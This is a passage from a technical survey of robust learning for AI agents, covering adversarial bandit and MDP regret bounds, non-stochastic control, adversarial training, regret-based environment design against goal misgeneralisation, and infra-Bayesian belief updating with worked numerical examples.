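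The proof bounds the sum of the weights in two ways. The sum can grow quickly only if the agent earns a lot, because the agent usually takes the actions with large weights. The sum is also at least as large as the weight of the best action, which grows with that action's estimated rewards. Combining the two gives a bound that holds for every assignment of rewards:

$$G_{\max} - E[G] \le (e-1)\,\eta\, G_{\max} + \frac{K \ln K}{\eta}.$$

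Here $G_{\max}$ is the total reward of the best single action and $G$ is the agent's total. A larger $\eta$ makes the agent shift its weights faster, which reduces the second term, but it also makes the agent explore more and react more to noise in its estimates, which increases the first. With the best choice of $\eta$, the bound is

$$2\sqrt{e-1}\,\sqrt{T K \ln K}.$$

For two actions and 10,000 rounds, the best $\eta$ is about 0.009, and the expected regret is at most about 309, or 3% of the largest possible reward. With a hundred times as many rounds, the bound is ten times as large, so it falls to 0.3% of the largest possible reward.

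No algorithm can do much better. Auer and colleagues prove that for any algorithm and any $T$, regret can be of order $\sqrt{KT}$ even when rewards are drawn from fixed distributions. In 10,000 rounds, for example, an agent cannot reliably tell an action that succeeds 50% of the time from one that succeeds 50.5% of the time, and always taking the worse one results in a regret of 50.

These guarantees depend on what nature knows. *Fast EXP3 Algorithms* (2025) states the usual rule, under which nature may know the agent's algorithm but must fix each round's rewards before the agent randomly draws its action. Nature may also react to the agent's earlier choices, in which case some bounds for rewards fixed in advance no longer apply, as *An algorithm with nearly optimal pseudo-regret for both stochastic and adversarial bandits* (2016) points out, but a variant called Exp3.P still has regret of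 about $\sqrt{KT}$ with high probability.

The bound is weak when losses are rare but large. In the bridge and detour example, a trip costs between 2 and 1000. Rescaling these costs to the range from 0 to 1 multiplies the bound by 998. For a thousand trips, the bound is then about 97,400, equivalent to about 98 falls into the river. It guarantees an average regret of at most 1 per trip only after about 9.5 million trips.

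### Rewards that change while transitions stay fixed

In an MDP, an action also affects which state comes next. *Minimax Optimal Regret Bound for Adversarial MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (Li and Tsuchiya, 2026) studies tasks with $T$ episodes of $H$ steps each. Every episode starts in the same state. The transition probabilities are unknown but never change, while nature may choose new losses for each episode. The agent sees only the losses along its own path and is compared with the best fixed policy in hindsight.

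Because the transitions are fixed, each policy $\pi$ has a fixed probability $q_\pi(s,a)$ of visiting state $s$ and taking action $a$ there during an episode. (In their setting, each state can occur at only one step.) The policy's expected loss in episode $t$ is

$$\sum_{s,a} q_\pi(s,a)\,\ell_t(s,a),$$

where $\ell_t$ contains that episode's losses. Its total over all episodes therefore depends only on the sum of the losses, and the benchmark is the best policy for an ordinary MDP with the average losses. The agent can learn much as Exp3 does, with visit probabilities in place of action probabilities.

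Exp3 is difficult to use here because it divides by a probability the agent doesn't fully know. The agent knows how likely it is to take an action in a given state, but its chance of reaching that state depends on the unknown transitions. Earlier algorithms divided by a cautious upper estimate, which increased the regret. Li and Tsuchiya's algorithm instead adds each observed loss to its updates gradually over later episodes, from which it also learns how often the earlier policy would have visited that state. Its regret is of order $H\sqrt{SAT}$ up to logarithms, where $S$ is the number of states and $A$ the number of actions. This is the first bound to match the known lower limit.

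The improvement matters only in very long runs. With 10 steps, 100 states, 4 actions and a million episodes, $H\sqrt{SAT}$ is 200,000, which is 2% of the largest possible loss, while the earlier bound of $HS\sqrt{AT}$ is 2 million. But the new bound has a second term that hardly depends on $T$, and in this example it is about 640 billion before constants and logarithms. The new bound is therefore larger than the largest possible loss until the agent has completed at least 64 billion episodes. *Closing the Horizon Gap in Policy Optimization for Adversarial MDPs* (2026) gives a bound with the earlier main term but a much smaller second term, about 4 million before constants and logarithms.

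### Transitions that change too

Learning becomes far harder if nature can also change the transitions in every episode. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, prove this with a problem that resembles a combination lock. The agent has to enter a secret code of $H$ binary digits, one per step, and gets a high reward only if every digit is correct. The state records whether the code has been right so far, but nature relabels the states at random in each episode, so the agent can't read this information. It learns something only from the final reward, as if it were facing $2^H$ separate actions. For $K$ episodes, the regret is at least of order

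$$\min\{\sqrt{2^H K},\; K\}.$$

With 30 steps, the agent needs on the order of a billion episodes before its average regret starts to fall.

Learning is still possible in principle. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Minimax Optimal Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, give an algorithm whose regret over $T$ episodes is of order $\sqrt{(SA)^H T}$ up to logarithms, where $S$ and $A$ now count the states and actions at each step, and prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate. Their benchmark is stronger than usual because it includes policies that remember the whole episode. Memory gives no advantage if the transitions never change, but if they change between episodes, a policy with memory can use early observations to infer which transitions apply in the current one. In one of their examples, the transitions alternate between two sets, and the best policy without memory has an average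 loss of 2/5, while a policy with memory has none.

*Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour, 2026) attributes the exponential growth to the agent's incomplete view of the transition function. If the agent learns the full function after each episode, its regret compared with the best memoryless policy grows only polynomially with the number of steps, even if it sees only the losses on its own path. However, the paper cites an earlier proof that no polynomial-time algorithm can achieve sublinear regret even with this information.

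Schlisselberg and colleagues also consider environments that are stable except at a few points, such as a communication network with one vulnerable router. If nature controls the transitions at only $\Lambda$ consecutive steps, the regret bound has $(SA)^{\Lambda+1}$ under the square root instead of $(SA)^H$. With 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, one vulnerable step reduces this factor from about $10^{32}$ to 1,600. The algorithm needs separate statistics only for the possible outcomes of the vulnerable steps, because everything else behaves the same way in every episode. If the agent doesn't know which steps are vulnerable, it can still learn, but its regret over $K$ episodes grows as $K^{2/3}$ instead of $\sqrt{K}$.

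Another approach is to use a weaker benchmark. Tian and colleagues treat nature as an opponent in a game and compare the agent with the value it could guarantee against the worst opponent. Their algorithm has regret of order $K^{2/3}$ against this benchmark, although it neither knows the transitions nor sees the opponent's moves. An agent can therefore learn to achieve about its worst-case value without a model of what nature can do. When nature is less harmful than the worst case, however, the agent may achieve much less than it could have.

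### Control under arbitrary disturbances

Many physical systems run continuously, without episodes. Agarwal, Bullins and colleagues (2019), in *Online Control with Adversarial Disturbances*, study a linear system

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + w_t,$$

where the agent knows the matrices $A$ and $B$, and $w_t$ can be any disturbance up to a fixed size. Nature also picks a convex cost function at each step, which the agent learns only after it has acted. Researchers call this problem *online non-stochastic control*. Earlier worst-case methods choose a controller for the most damaging disturbances. Agarwal and colleagues consider that too pessimistic and let the agent adapt to the disturbances that actually occur.

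The agent sees the state, so after each step it can work out the disturbance as $w_t = x_{t+1} - Ax_t - Bu_t$. It then uses recent disturbances to choose its next action:

$$u_t = -F x_t + \sum_{i=1}^{m} M_i\, w_{t-i}.$$

The designer chooses the matrix $F$ in advance to keep the system stable, and the agent learns the matrices $M_i$. Suppose $x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t + w_t$ and a steady wind adds 1 at every step. With $u_t = -x_t/2$, the system settles at 2, because halving 2 and adding 1 gives 2 again. If the agent also subtracts the last disturbance, it cancels the wind and the system settles at 0. The agent doesn't need to know in advance that the wind will be steady.

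The state depends linearly on the matrices $M_i$, so the cost is a convex function of them, and the agent can improve them by gradient descent. At each step, it moves them slightly in the direction that would have reduced the latest cost. Learning $F$ directly would be harder. With $u_t = -f x_t$ in the example, the effect of a disturbance is multiplied by $(1-f)^3$ after three steps, and powers like this generally make the cost non-convex in $f$.

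In a stable system, the effect of each disturbance fades, so the agent needs to consider only the recent past. If the effect halves at every step, for example, less than a millionth of it remains after 20 steps. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the agent's *policy regret* grows as $\sqrt{T}$, up to a logarithmic factor. Policy regret is the agent's total cost minus the total cost of the best fixed controller of the form $u_t = -Fx_t$, evaluated in the states that controller would itself have reached. The benchmark controller is chosen with full knowledge of the disturbances and costs.

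Other papers change the assumptions. *The Nonstochastic Control Problem* (2019) gives an algorithm for agents that don't know $A$ and $B$, with regret of order $T^{2/3}$. *Logarithmic Regret for Adversarial Online Control* (2020) reduces the regret to a logarithm of $T$ for known systems with fixed quadratic costs.

### Why low regret does not make an agent safe

An agent with low regret does nearly as well as its benchmark, but the benchmark may do badly. In control, *Making Non-Stochastic Control (Almost) as Easy as Stochastic* (2020) notes that sublinear regret against the best possible controller is impossible if nature chooses the costs, even in simple systems without disturbances. Researchers therefore compare the agent with a restricted class of controllers.

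Hebbar and Langbort (2025), in *Revisiting Regret Benchmarks in Online Non-Stochastic Control*, show that the usual class of controllers can be a weak benchmark. Suppose there are no disturbances and the cost at every step is $|x-5|$. Every stabilising controller of the form $u_t = -Fx_t$ drives the state to 0, where the cost is 5 per step. An agent that does the same has no regret, although a suitable constant input could hold the state at 5, where the cost is zero. Hebbar and Langbort therefore use the best constant input as their benchmark and again prove regret of order $\sqrt{T}$. Hebbar, Hutchinson and colleagues (2026), in *Steady-state Based Approach to Online Non-stochastic Control*, prove the same rate for a larger benchmark class, which contains every resting state that a stabilising linear controller with a constant offset can maintain.

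A better benchmark does not protect the agent from irreversible mistakes. The results above mostly assume that such mistakes can't happen. In Exp3's problem, every round offers the same actions. In the MDP results, the agent starts over each episode. In control, the designer's matrix $F$ makes the effects of past errors fade.

Without such an assumption, sublinear regret can be impossible. Suppose one door leads to a room where the agent earns 1 at every step, and the other leads to a pit where it earns nothing forever. If the doors look the same and a coin flip determines which one leads to the pit, any agent that goes through a door has a 1/2 chance of falling in. Its expected regret compared with the better door is then at least half the number of steps, whatever algorithm it uses.

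The usual definition of regret can also leave out the damage entirely. Suppose an agent has a red button and a blue button, and each pays 1 per round until the agent first presses red. After that, both pay 0 forever. If the agent presses red in the first round, it earns 1 in total. The usual definition holds each round's rewards fixed, so always pressing blue would also have earned 1, and the agent's cumulative regret is zero. But if the agent had pressed blue every time, it would have earned 1 in every round. Policy regret counts this loss because it takes into account how nature would have responded.

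The exploration that keeps Exp3's regret low makes such a mistake almost certain. With two actions, 10,000 rounds and the best $\eta$, the agent takes each action at least 45 times on average, however low that action's rewards have been. A designer who suspects that some actions are irreversible can let the agent explore in a simulator instead.

### Training against an adversary

Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, presented an early way to learn worst-case values from experience. Ordinary Q-learning moves its estimate $Q(s,a)$ of an action's long-run cost a little towards each new sample, so that the estimate approaches an average. Heger's version keeps the worst sample. In the form that Tosatto (2018), in *Risk Aware RL*, gives in lecture slides, restated for costs, the update is

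$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow \max\Bigl\{Q(s,a),\; c + \gamma \min_{a'} Q(s',a')\Bigr\},$$

where $c$ is the cost the agent has just paid, $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is the discount factor.

For the robot at the river, both estimates start at 0. The first safe crossing raises the bridge's estimate to 2, and the first fall raises it to 1000, where it stays however many safe crossings follow. The detour's estimate never exceeds 14. The robot learns the worst-case choice without estimating probabilities, but only after falling in once. A single false reading of a high cost would also stay in its estimates forever. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* calls the worst-case criterion "typically too restrictive".

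Bad outcomes can take a long time to occur by chance, so a designer can train a second agent to cause them. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017), this adversary applies forces to destabilise a simulated robot and gains whatever reward the robot loses. The method treats errors in the simulator as extra forces. If the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, for example, the robot experiences more drag. The researchers trained agents on five simulated tasks, including balancing a pendulum and walking. These agents coped better than ordinary agents with differences between training and test conditions, and outperformed them even with no adversary present.

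Later work found weaknesses in this method. A robot may learn to counter one particular adversary. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020) describes a robot that keeps compensating for a push after the adversary has gone, which may make it unstable. It also shows that new adversaries can exploit a policy trained against a single one, and that training against a population gives better protection. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training*, argue that a purely hostile adversary can make agents too conservative and training unstable. Their adversary creates situations that are hard but still solvable. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) reports earlier findings that training may fail to converge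 even in simple linear systems, and that the method does not explicitly account for catastrophic risks.

An adversary trained in this way gives no guarantee, unlike a planner that computes the worst case exactly. Even if the robot withstands every push the adversary tries, a push it didn't find might still knock the robot over.

### Choosing training environments by regret

An adversary that designs whole environments can easily make the agent fail by making the task impossible, but the agent learns nothing from that. In *regret-based environment design*, the adversary instead looks for environments where the agent does much worse than the best policy could. An impossible task gives no regret, because the best policy fails too. This method applies minimax regret, the rule for a single choice, to the agent's whole training.

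In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) test whether this prevents *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent stays capable in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. In their main example, a mouse should find the cheese in a maze. The cheese is in the top left corner in most training mazes, so the mouse can do well by learning to go there. The mistake becomes visible only in *distinguishing* mazes, where the cheese is somewhere else.

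Suppose 1% of the training mazes are distinguishing and the best possible return in each maze is at most 1. A mouse that always goes to the corner has an average return at most 0.01 below the best, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best average return may produce such a mouse. If every maze after deployment is distinguishing, that mouse could fail nearly every time.

Minimising the maximum regret rules this out. The agent sees which maze it is in, so some policy is optimal in every maze, and the smallest possible maximum regret is zero. If training gets within 0.01 of zero, the agent's regret is at most 0.01 in every maze, and therefore at most 0.01 on average under any new mixture of the same mazes.

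Real training only approximates this, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran experiments in three simulated mazes. In "Cheese in the Corner" and "Cheese on a Dish", the mouse may learn to go to the corner or the dish instead of the cheese. In "Keys and Chests", the mouse needs keys to open chests, but training mazes usually have few keys and many chests, so it may learn to collect keys for their own sake. The researchers varied the share of distinguishing mazes in the training distribution from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and tested the agents on 256 distinguishing mazes.

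They compared three training methods. Domain randomisation draws mazes from the fixed training distribution. PLR stores the mazes with the highest estimated regret and trains on those. ACCEL does the same but also makes random changes to the stored mazes. PLR and ACCEL each used one of two regret estimates. One compared the agent's return with its best previous return in that maze, and the other compared it with the true maximum, which a separate program computed.

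| Training method | Where it generalised correctly |
|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | from a share of about 1% in "Cheese on a Dish" and about 10% in the other two |
| PLR and ACCEL, either estimate | from 1% or lower in "Cheese in the Corner" |
| ACCEL with the true maximum | at every share above zero, in all three environments |

The regret-based methods worked because they usually trained on distinguishing mazes far more often than these occurred in the training distribution. The exception was ACCEL in "Keys and Chests", which did worse than domain randomisation when it estimated regret from the agent's own best return. Chests are rare in the distinguishing mazes, so the agent seldom got a high return by luck, and ACCEL underestimated how much better the agent could have done. This is a serious practical limit because designers of complex environments usually can't compute the true maximum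 return.

Training can also stall when some regret is unavoidable, as when an agent has to guess between two identical doors. An adversary that maximises regret may keep choosing such environments even when the agent could still improve in others. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) reports this stagnation in experiments and introduces ReMiDi, an algorithm that lets the agent keep learning in the other environments.

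All of these methods need training environments that expose the agent's mistake. When every training maze had the cheese in the corner, ACCEL prevented misgeneralisation only in a version whose random changes could move the cheese elsewhere. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the reward is correct in the rare mazes where the cheese is not in the corner. If the designer's reward function had mistakenly rewarded the mouse for reaching the corner in those mazes too, the adversary would have found no regret in them.

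## How can an agent update beliefs that are sets of distributions?

The learners in the previous section mostly worked without a model of how nature behaves. A Bayesian agent instead has a prior over many complete models and picks the policy with the best average result. This relies on *realizability*, the assumption that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. As Gelb (2025) explains in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, if the agent gives the true environment any prior probability above zero, its predictions become accurate along the path it follows. If that probability is zero, the agent may never predict well.

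### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

Gelb gives the example of an agent that predicts coin flips. It assumes that the flips are independent, with the same unknown chance of heads each time, and initially treats every value of that chance as equally likely. After $h$ heads in $n$ flips, Bayes' rule gives a probability of $(h+1)/(n+2)$ that the next flip lands heads. If heads and tails alternate, the prediction settles near 1/2, which matches the overall share of heads.

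But suppose the coin lands heads once, then tails twice, heads four times, tails eight times, and so on. After the eight tails, the agent has seen 5 heads and 10 tails, so it gives tails a probability of 11/17. The next 16 flips are all heads, which raises its probability for heads to 2/3 just before a run of 32 tails. Its probability for heads swings between about 1/3 and 2/3 forever, while an agent that predicted a repeat of the last flip would be wrong only once per run.

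Missing hypotheses can also cost an agent money. In another of Gelb's examples, Omega, who predicts people very well, has two unrelated yes-or-no questions, and each answer is yes with probability 1/2. Omega asks Bob one of them, and Bob can bet on an answer or decline. He wins $1.10 if he is right and loses $1 if he is wrong. Bob has a theory of how Omega picks the question, in which the choice does not depend on how he would answer. Whichever question he gets, he therefore thinks at least one of the two answers is at least 50% likely to be right, and he expects to gain at least 5 cents by betting on it. In fact, Omega knows the answers and foresees Bob's bets, and it asks a question he will get wrong whenever there is one. Bob wins only if he would be right about both questions, which happens a quarter of the time, so he loses an average of 47.5 cents per bet.

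Ingrid uses a credal set that covers every way Omega's choice could be related to the true answers. For any bets she might plan, the set contains a distribution under which Omega asks the question she gets wrong. Her worst expected result from betting is therefore negative, so she declines. Bob's trouble comes from a missing hypothesis rather than from Bayes' rule, and he could protect himself too by adding the hypothesis that Omega's choice depends on his bets.

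An agent in the real world cannot add every hypothesis it might need. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Vanessa Kosoy argues that an agent has to compute with all its hypotheses, so each must be simpler than the agent. The world contains the agent, and perhaps other agents that are more complex, so none of its hypotheses can be a complete model of the world. A commenter on Gelb's essay doubts that complexity always prevents learning. Suppose a function assigns a number to every network, and the learner knows that the number is the size of either the largest group of points that are all connected to each other or the largest group with no connections between them. Both are very hard to compute for large networks, but the learner can find out which one the function gives by asking for its value on a network in which every point is connected to every other. A reply under the essay accepts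 this example but calls such cases contrived, since nobody could write down a learnable list of hypotheses that contains an exact description of the universe.

### Conditioning each distribution separately

The obvious way for an agent to update a credal set is to apply Bayes' rule to every distribution in it, but this can fail in two ways.

An agent whose beliefs are a set of distributions may learn nothing from new evidence. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) describes an urn with 100 red, blue and yellow balls in an unknown mix. Someone repeatedly draws a ball and puts it back. Each distribution in the agent's set corresponds to one mix and treats the draws as independent, so a red ball does not change its prediction for the next draw. After a thousand red balls in a row, the set still contains the mix with 1 red ball and 99 yellow ones. The paper treats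 this *belief inertia* as a defect of the standard model, but notes that the philosopher Rinard instead argues that nobody should begin with such a wide set.

One remedy is to give each distribution a weight and increase the weights of those that predicted the evidence well. *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (2015) describes this method, *likelihood updating*, which Halpern and Leung introduced in 2012. If two mixes start with equal weights, then after ten red balls are drawn, the mix with 90 red balls has about 3.5 billion times the weight of the mix with 10.

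The agent may also abandon a plan that it had good reason to make. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy, 2020) illustrates this with a game, which we change slightly here to make the effect stronger. The agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". It is in one of two worlds and has no probabilities for them. In the copy world, it earns 1 if it names the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In the reverse world, it earns 0.5 after tails whatever it says, but after heads it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0.1 for saying "heads".

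| | Copy world | Reverse world | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the flip: plan to say "tails" always | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Before the flip: plan to match the coin | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| After heads: say "tails" | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| After heads: say "heads" | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Before the flip, the best plan without randomising is to say "tails" whatever the coin shows. If the coin lands heads, conditioning leaves both worlds in the set, because heads had a probability of 1/2 in each. The agent now prefers to say "heads", because its worst case is 0.1 instead of 0. An agent that reasons this way ends up matching the coin, which guarantees only 0.3 overall. Randomising does not remove the conflict. Before the flip, the agent would plan to say "heads" after heads about 26% of the time, but once it sees heads, it would do so about 53% of the time. Weighting the worlds by likelihood does not help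 either, because heads was equally likely in both.

Decision theorists call this *dynamic inconsistency*. It is arguable whether this is a mistake, since the coin has already landed and perhaps only what can still happen should matter. But a designer who wants a guarantee for the whole game has to care about the whole plan, and here the agent lowers the guarantee from 0.5 to 0.3 by changing its plan partway through. The agent could avoid this by committing to a policy in advance. To reconsider its policy during the game without losing the guarantee, it needs to remember more than a set of distributions.

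### A scale and an offset

*Infra-Bayesianism* is a theory that Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, who wrote the introduction to it as Diffractor. In its simplest form, each hypothesis is a credal set, and the agent has a prior over these sets. Suppose the environment produces an endless sequence of bits. One hypothesis might be that every even-numbered bit is 0. As a credal set, it contains all the distributions with that property, however the odd bits behave. An agent can learn this pattern and profit from it even if the odd bits are too complex for it to model. If hypothesis $i$ has prior weight $w_i$ and credal set $C_i$, the value of a policy $\pi$ is

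$$V(\pi) = \sum_i w_i \min_{P \in C_i} E_{P,\pi}[\text{return}],$$

where the return is the agent's total reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The agent averages over hypotheses as a Bayesian would and takes the worst case within each one.

To make updates consistent with earlier plans, Diffractor and Kosoy replace each distribution by an *affine measure*, or a-measure. This is a pair $(\lambda\mu, b)$, in which $\mu$ is a probability distribution over histories, $\lambda \ge 0$ is a scale and $b \ge 0$ is an offset. It gives a return function $f$ the value

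$$\lambda E_\mu[f] + b.$$

An *infradistribution* is a set of a-measures that meets some further conditions. The value of $f$ under an infradistribution is the lowest value that any a-measure in the set gives $f$. An ordinary distribution is an a-measure with $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 0$.

When the agent observes an event, it updates every a-measure in two steps. Let $L$ be 1 in histories where the event happens and 0 elsewhere, and let $g$ be the return the agent would have received in the other histories. The first step is

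$$(\lambda\mu,\; b) \;\mapsto\; \bigl(\lambda\mu L,\;\; b + \lambda E_\mu[(1-L)\,g]\bigr).$$

The agent first keeps only the part of $\mu$ where the event happens, without scaling it back up, and adds the expected return from the ruled-out branches to the offset. It then renormalises by subtracting one constant from every offset and dividing every measure and offset by another, so that a guaranteed return of 0 has value 0 and a guaranteed return of 1 has value 1.

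Suppose there are two distributions in the set. The first gave the observed event a probability of 0.9 and the second gave it 0.1, and the agent would have had a return of 1 if the event had not happened. Let $E_1$ and $E_2$ be a plan's expected returns under the two distributions, given the event. After the first step, the plan has the values

$$0.9\,E_1 + 0.1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.1\,E_2 + 0.9.$$

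A return of 0 would have the values 0.1 and 0.9, so its worst-case value is 0.1. A return of 1 has the value 1 under both. The agent therefore subtracts 0.1 and divides by 0.9, which gives

$$E_1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0.1\,E_2 + 0.8}{0.9}.$$

The second value can't fall below 0.89, so the second distribution affects the decision only if $E_1$ is higher than that. Suppose one plan has $E_1 = 0.8$ and $E_2 = 0$, and another has 0.3 for both. An agent that conditioned each distribution separately would compare worst cases of 0 and 0.3 and choose the second plan. With the new update, the worst cases are 0.8 and 0.3, so the agent chooses the first plan, as it would have done before the observation.

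Whether the second distribution, which predicted the event badly, has less influence after the update depends on $g$. If the return outside the event had been 0 instead of 1, the values after renormalising would be $9E_1$ and $E_2$. The worst cases for the two plans would then be 0 and 0.3, so the agent would choose the second plan, as it would have planned beforehand. With no return outside the event, the agent's total under the second distribution is very low, so a cautious planner tries to improve its result under that distribution. The update preserves the agent's original priorities rather than tracking which distribution is more credible.

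In the coin game, an agent that says "tails" after tails has an offset of 0.5 in the copy world and 0.25 in the reverse world. After the agent sees heads and renormalises, it adds 0.5 to every return in the copy world. Saying "tails" now has a worst case of 0.5 and saying "heads" has a worst case of 0.1, so the agent keeps to its plan.

If the set contains a single distribution, the offset cancels and the update is Bayes' rule. Otherwise, the agent must know what it would have done in the branches that did not happen and how well that would have gone. For example, if a coin lands heads, an agent that has forgotten what it planned to do on tails cannot update.

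### Would a doomsday hypothesis take over?

A worst-case agent might consider it possible that the world is about to end no matter what the agent does. If this possibility is in the same credal set as all the others, the agent is indifferent between all plans, just as an agent using maximin was indifferent between Harsanyi's two jobs once both could end in a fatal accident.

Infra-Bayesianism avoids this if doomsday is a separate hypothesis with its own prior weight. Suppose it has a weight of 0.05 and an ordinary hypothesis has 0.95. Under the ordinary hypothesis, working guarantees a return of 1 and staying in bed guarantees 0.2. The doomsday hypothesis adds 0 to both plans, so the totals are 0.95 for working and 0.19 for staying in bed. It would not change the ranking at any weight below 1, because it adds the same amount to every plan. The same is true of a hypothesis under which everything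 turns out wonderfully whatever the agent does.

A hypothesis about a disaster still affects the comparison between actions if the agent can make the disaster even slightly less bad. Suppose a hostile force can do more damage when more fuel is available, so that the guaranteed return is 0 if the agent carries on but 0.5 if it destroys all the fuel. Under the ordinary hypothesis, destroying the fuel reduces the return from 1 to 0.2. If the ordinary hypothesis has a weight of 0.95 and the hostile one 0.05, the weighted return is 0.95 for carrying on and 0.215 for destroying the fuel. The agent would destroy the fuel only if the hostile hypothesis had a weight above about 0.62. But if both possibilities were in one credal set, the worst case would be 0 for carrying on and 0.2 for destroying the fuel, so the agent would destroy the fuel however implausible the threat was.

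Since returns lie between 0 and 1, a hypothesis with weight $w$ can change the difference between two plans by at most $w$. A hypothesis with a small weight is therefore unlikely to change the agent's choice when ordinary decisions make a large difference to the return. But if the scale has to include a catastrophe so bad that ordinary decisions change the return by only 0.001, a weight of about 0.001 can be enough to change what the agent does. The reply to the doomsday objection therefore brings back something like probabilities. The designer has to decide which possibilities get weights and which go into a set without them, and a bad choice can make the agent reckless or useless.

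### What such an agent can learn

An agent that updates consistently may still learn nothing useful. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, study when such an agent does learn. In each of $T$ rounds, the agent takes an action $a$, receives an observation $o$, and earns a reward $r(a,o)$ between 0 and 1. It knows $r$. Each hypothesis $M$ assigns every action $a$ a credal set $M(a)$ of distributions over observations. Nature may pick a different distribution each round and react to everything that has happened so far. A hypothesis is true if nature's choice always lies in $M(a)$ for the action taken, so several hypotheses can be true at once.

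Appel and Kosoy compare the agent with the worst-case value of a true hypothesis:

$$\text{regret} = T \cdot \max_a \min_{P \in M(a)} E_P[r] \;-\; E[\text{total reward}].$$

If this grows more slowly than $T$ for every true hypothesis, the agent's average reward eventually approaches or exceeds the best guarantee that any of them offers. The list must still include a true hypothesis, but that hypothesis need not describe the environment completely. For example, a household robot could have precise distributions for how objects move and wide sets of distributions for what people do.

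Their algorithm has to forecast observations and choose actions. For the forecasts it runs a prediction market in which each hypothesis is a bettor. The market sets its odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. If the forecasts stray too far from the sets of a true hypothesis, that bettor makes a profit, but it can never own more than all the wealth, so the total error has a limit. With 1,000 hypotheses, the sum of the squared errors stays below about 12 with 99% probability, however many rounds there are. (The measure of error for a single round lies between 0 and 1.)

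Forecasts can agree with a true hypothesis and still overestimate the reward. If the hypothesis is that an action earns at least 0.7 and the action earns 0.8, a forecast of 0.9 is too high but still fits the hypothesis. The market therefore has an extra, pessimistic bettor that profits whenever the forecasts overestimate the reward. The algorithm then looks for a random mixture of actions that either earns nearly as much as it should or produces evidence that separates the remaining hypotheses.

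Appel and Kosoy apply this to two problems. One is the *robust linear bandit*, in which $Z$ numbers describe each hypothesis through linear constraints on the probabilities. Their regret bound is of order $\sqrt{T}$ up to logarithmic factors and grows in proportion to $Z$, whereas Kosoy's earlier bound grew with $Z^2$. The new bound also depends on the geometry of the constraints, but not on the number of actions.

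The other problem is learning a robust MDP whose sets of transition probabilities are unknown. The agent plays $T$ episodes of $H$ steps, with $S$ states and $A$ actions, and each episode starts afresh. If nature has some way to keep the expected total reward from any point in an episode to at most 1, the regret is at most of order

$$H\sqrt{S^3 A T}$$

up to logarithms. The earlier bound by Tian and colleagues grows as $T^{2/3}$. On the same scale of rewards, the new bound is smaller only after about $S^7 A$ episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. For 10 states and 4 actions, that is 40 million.

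To prove the bound, Appel and Kosoy show that the agent can restrict itself to very incomplete hypotheses. Each hypothesis pairs every state with one recommended action and a lower limit on how well that action turns out on average, and it predicts nothing about the other actions. The agent can therefore learn which actions are reliable without learning how the whole environment works.

The bounds are stated in terms of the number of episodes and don't cover computing time. Appel and Kosoy state that their algorithm is not computationally efficient, and they leave open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ with only polynomial dependence on the other quantities. Such an algorithm exists for agents that can see nature's moves, but a robot usually sees only the result.

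### The first working agents

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, May 2026) presented the first implementation of an infra-Bayesian learner. It handles problems without states, such as bandits. An infradistribution generally contains infinitely many a-measures, but only its corners can determine the worst case. The first step of the update maps straight lines to straight lines, so it creates no new corners, and the program can store a short list of corners and update each one. With a single a-measure, the agent behaved exactly like a Bayesian one in four test problems, as it should.

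One experiment gives the agent two arms to pull. The first pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second pays 1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. Both probabilities may change at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. Its regret is highest when the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4, at 0.3 per step. A Bayesian agent that is certain the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4 pulls the first arm, and its regret can reach 0.5 per step if they are actually 0.3 and 0.8.

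This comparison is weak because the Bayesian agents were certain of one corner of the allowed range. As Aryal and colleagues acknowledge, a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the range would also pull the second arm. The infra-Bayesian agent also never learns from its rewards here, even if the first arm is better for a million steps. The Exp3 algorithm from the previous section would also eventually average at least about 0.4, provided nature sets the probabilities before the agent draws its arm, and it would earn more if the first arm were better.

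Aryal and colleagues also test *Newcomb's problem*, in which a predictor has already guessed what the agent will do. The agent can take only a closed box, or take both the closed box and an open box that contains $1. The closed box contains $10 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Taking one box pays more on average if the predictor is right more than 55% of the time, and the agent made the better choice at every level of accuracy. But it knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so it had nothing to learn and no worst case to consider. The result depends on evaluating whole policies, including their effect on the prediction, which an agent with ordinary probabilities could also do.

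In the most informative experiment, an agent chooses between two arms without knowing which is better. One gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7, the other with probability 0.3. In a risky world, the better arm also has a small chance of giving a reward of −1,000, a trap that is absent in a safe world. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns ordinary probabilities to which arm is better but none to whether the world is risky. The Bayesian agents in the table always pull the arm with the highest expected reward.

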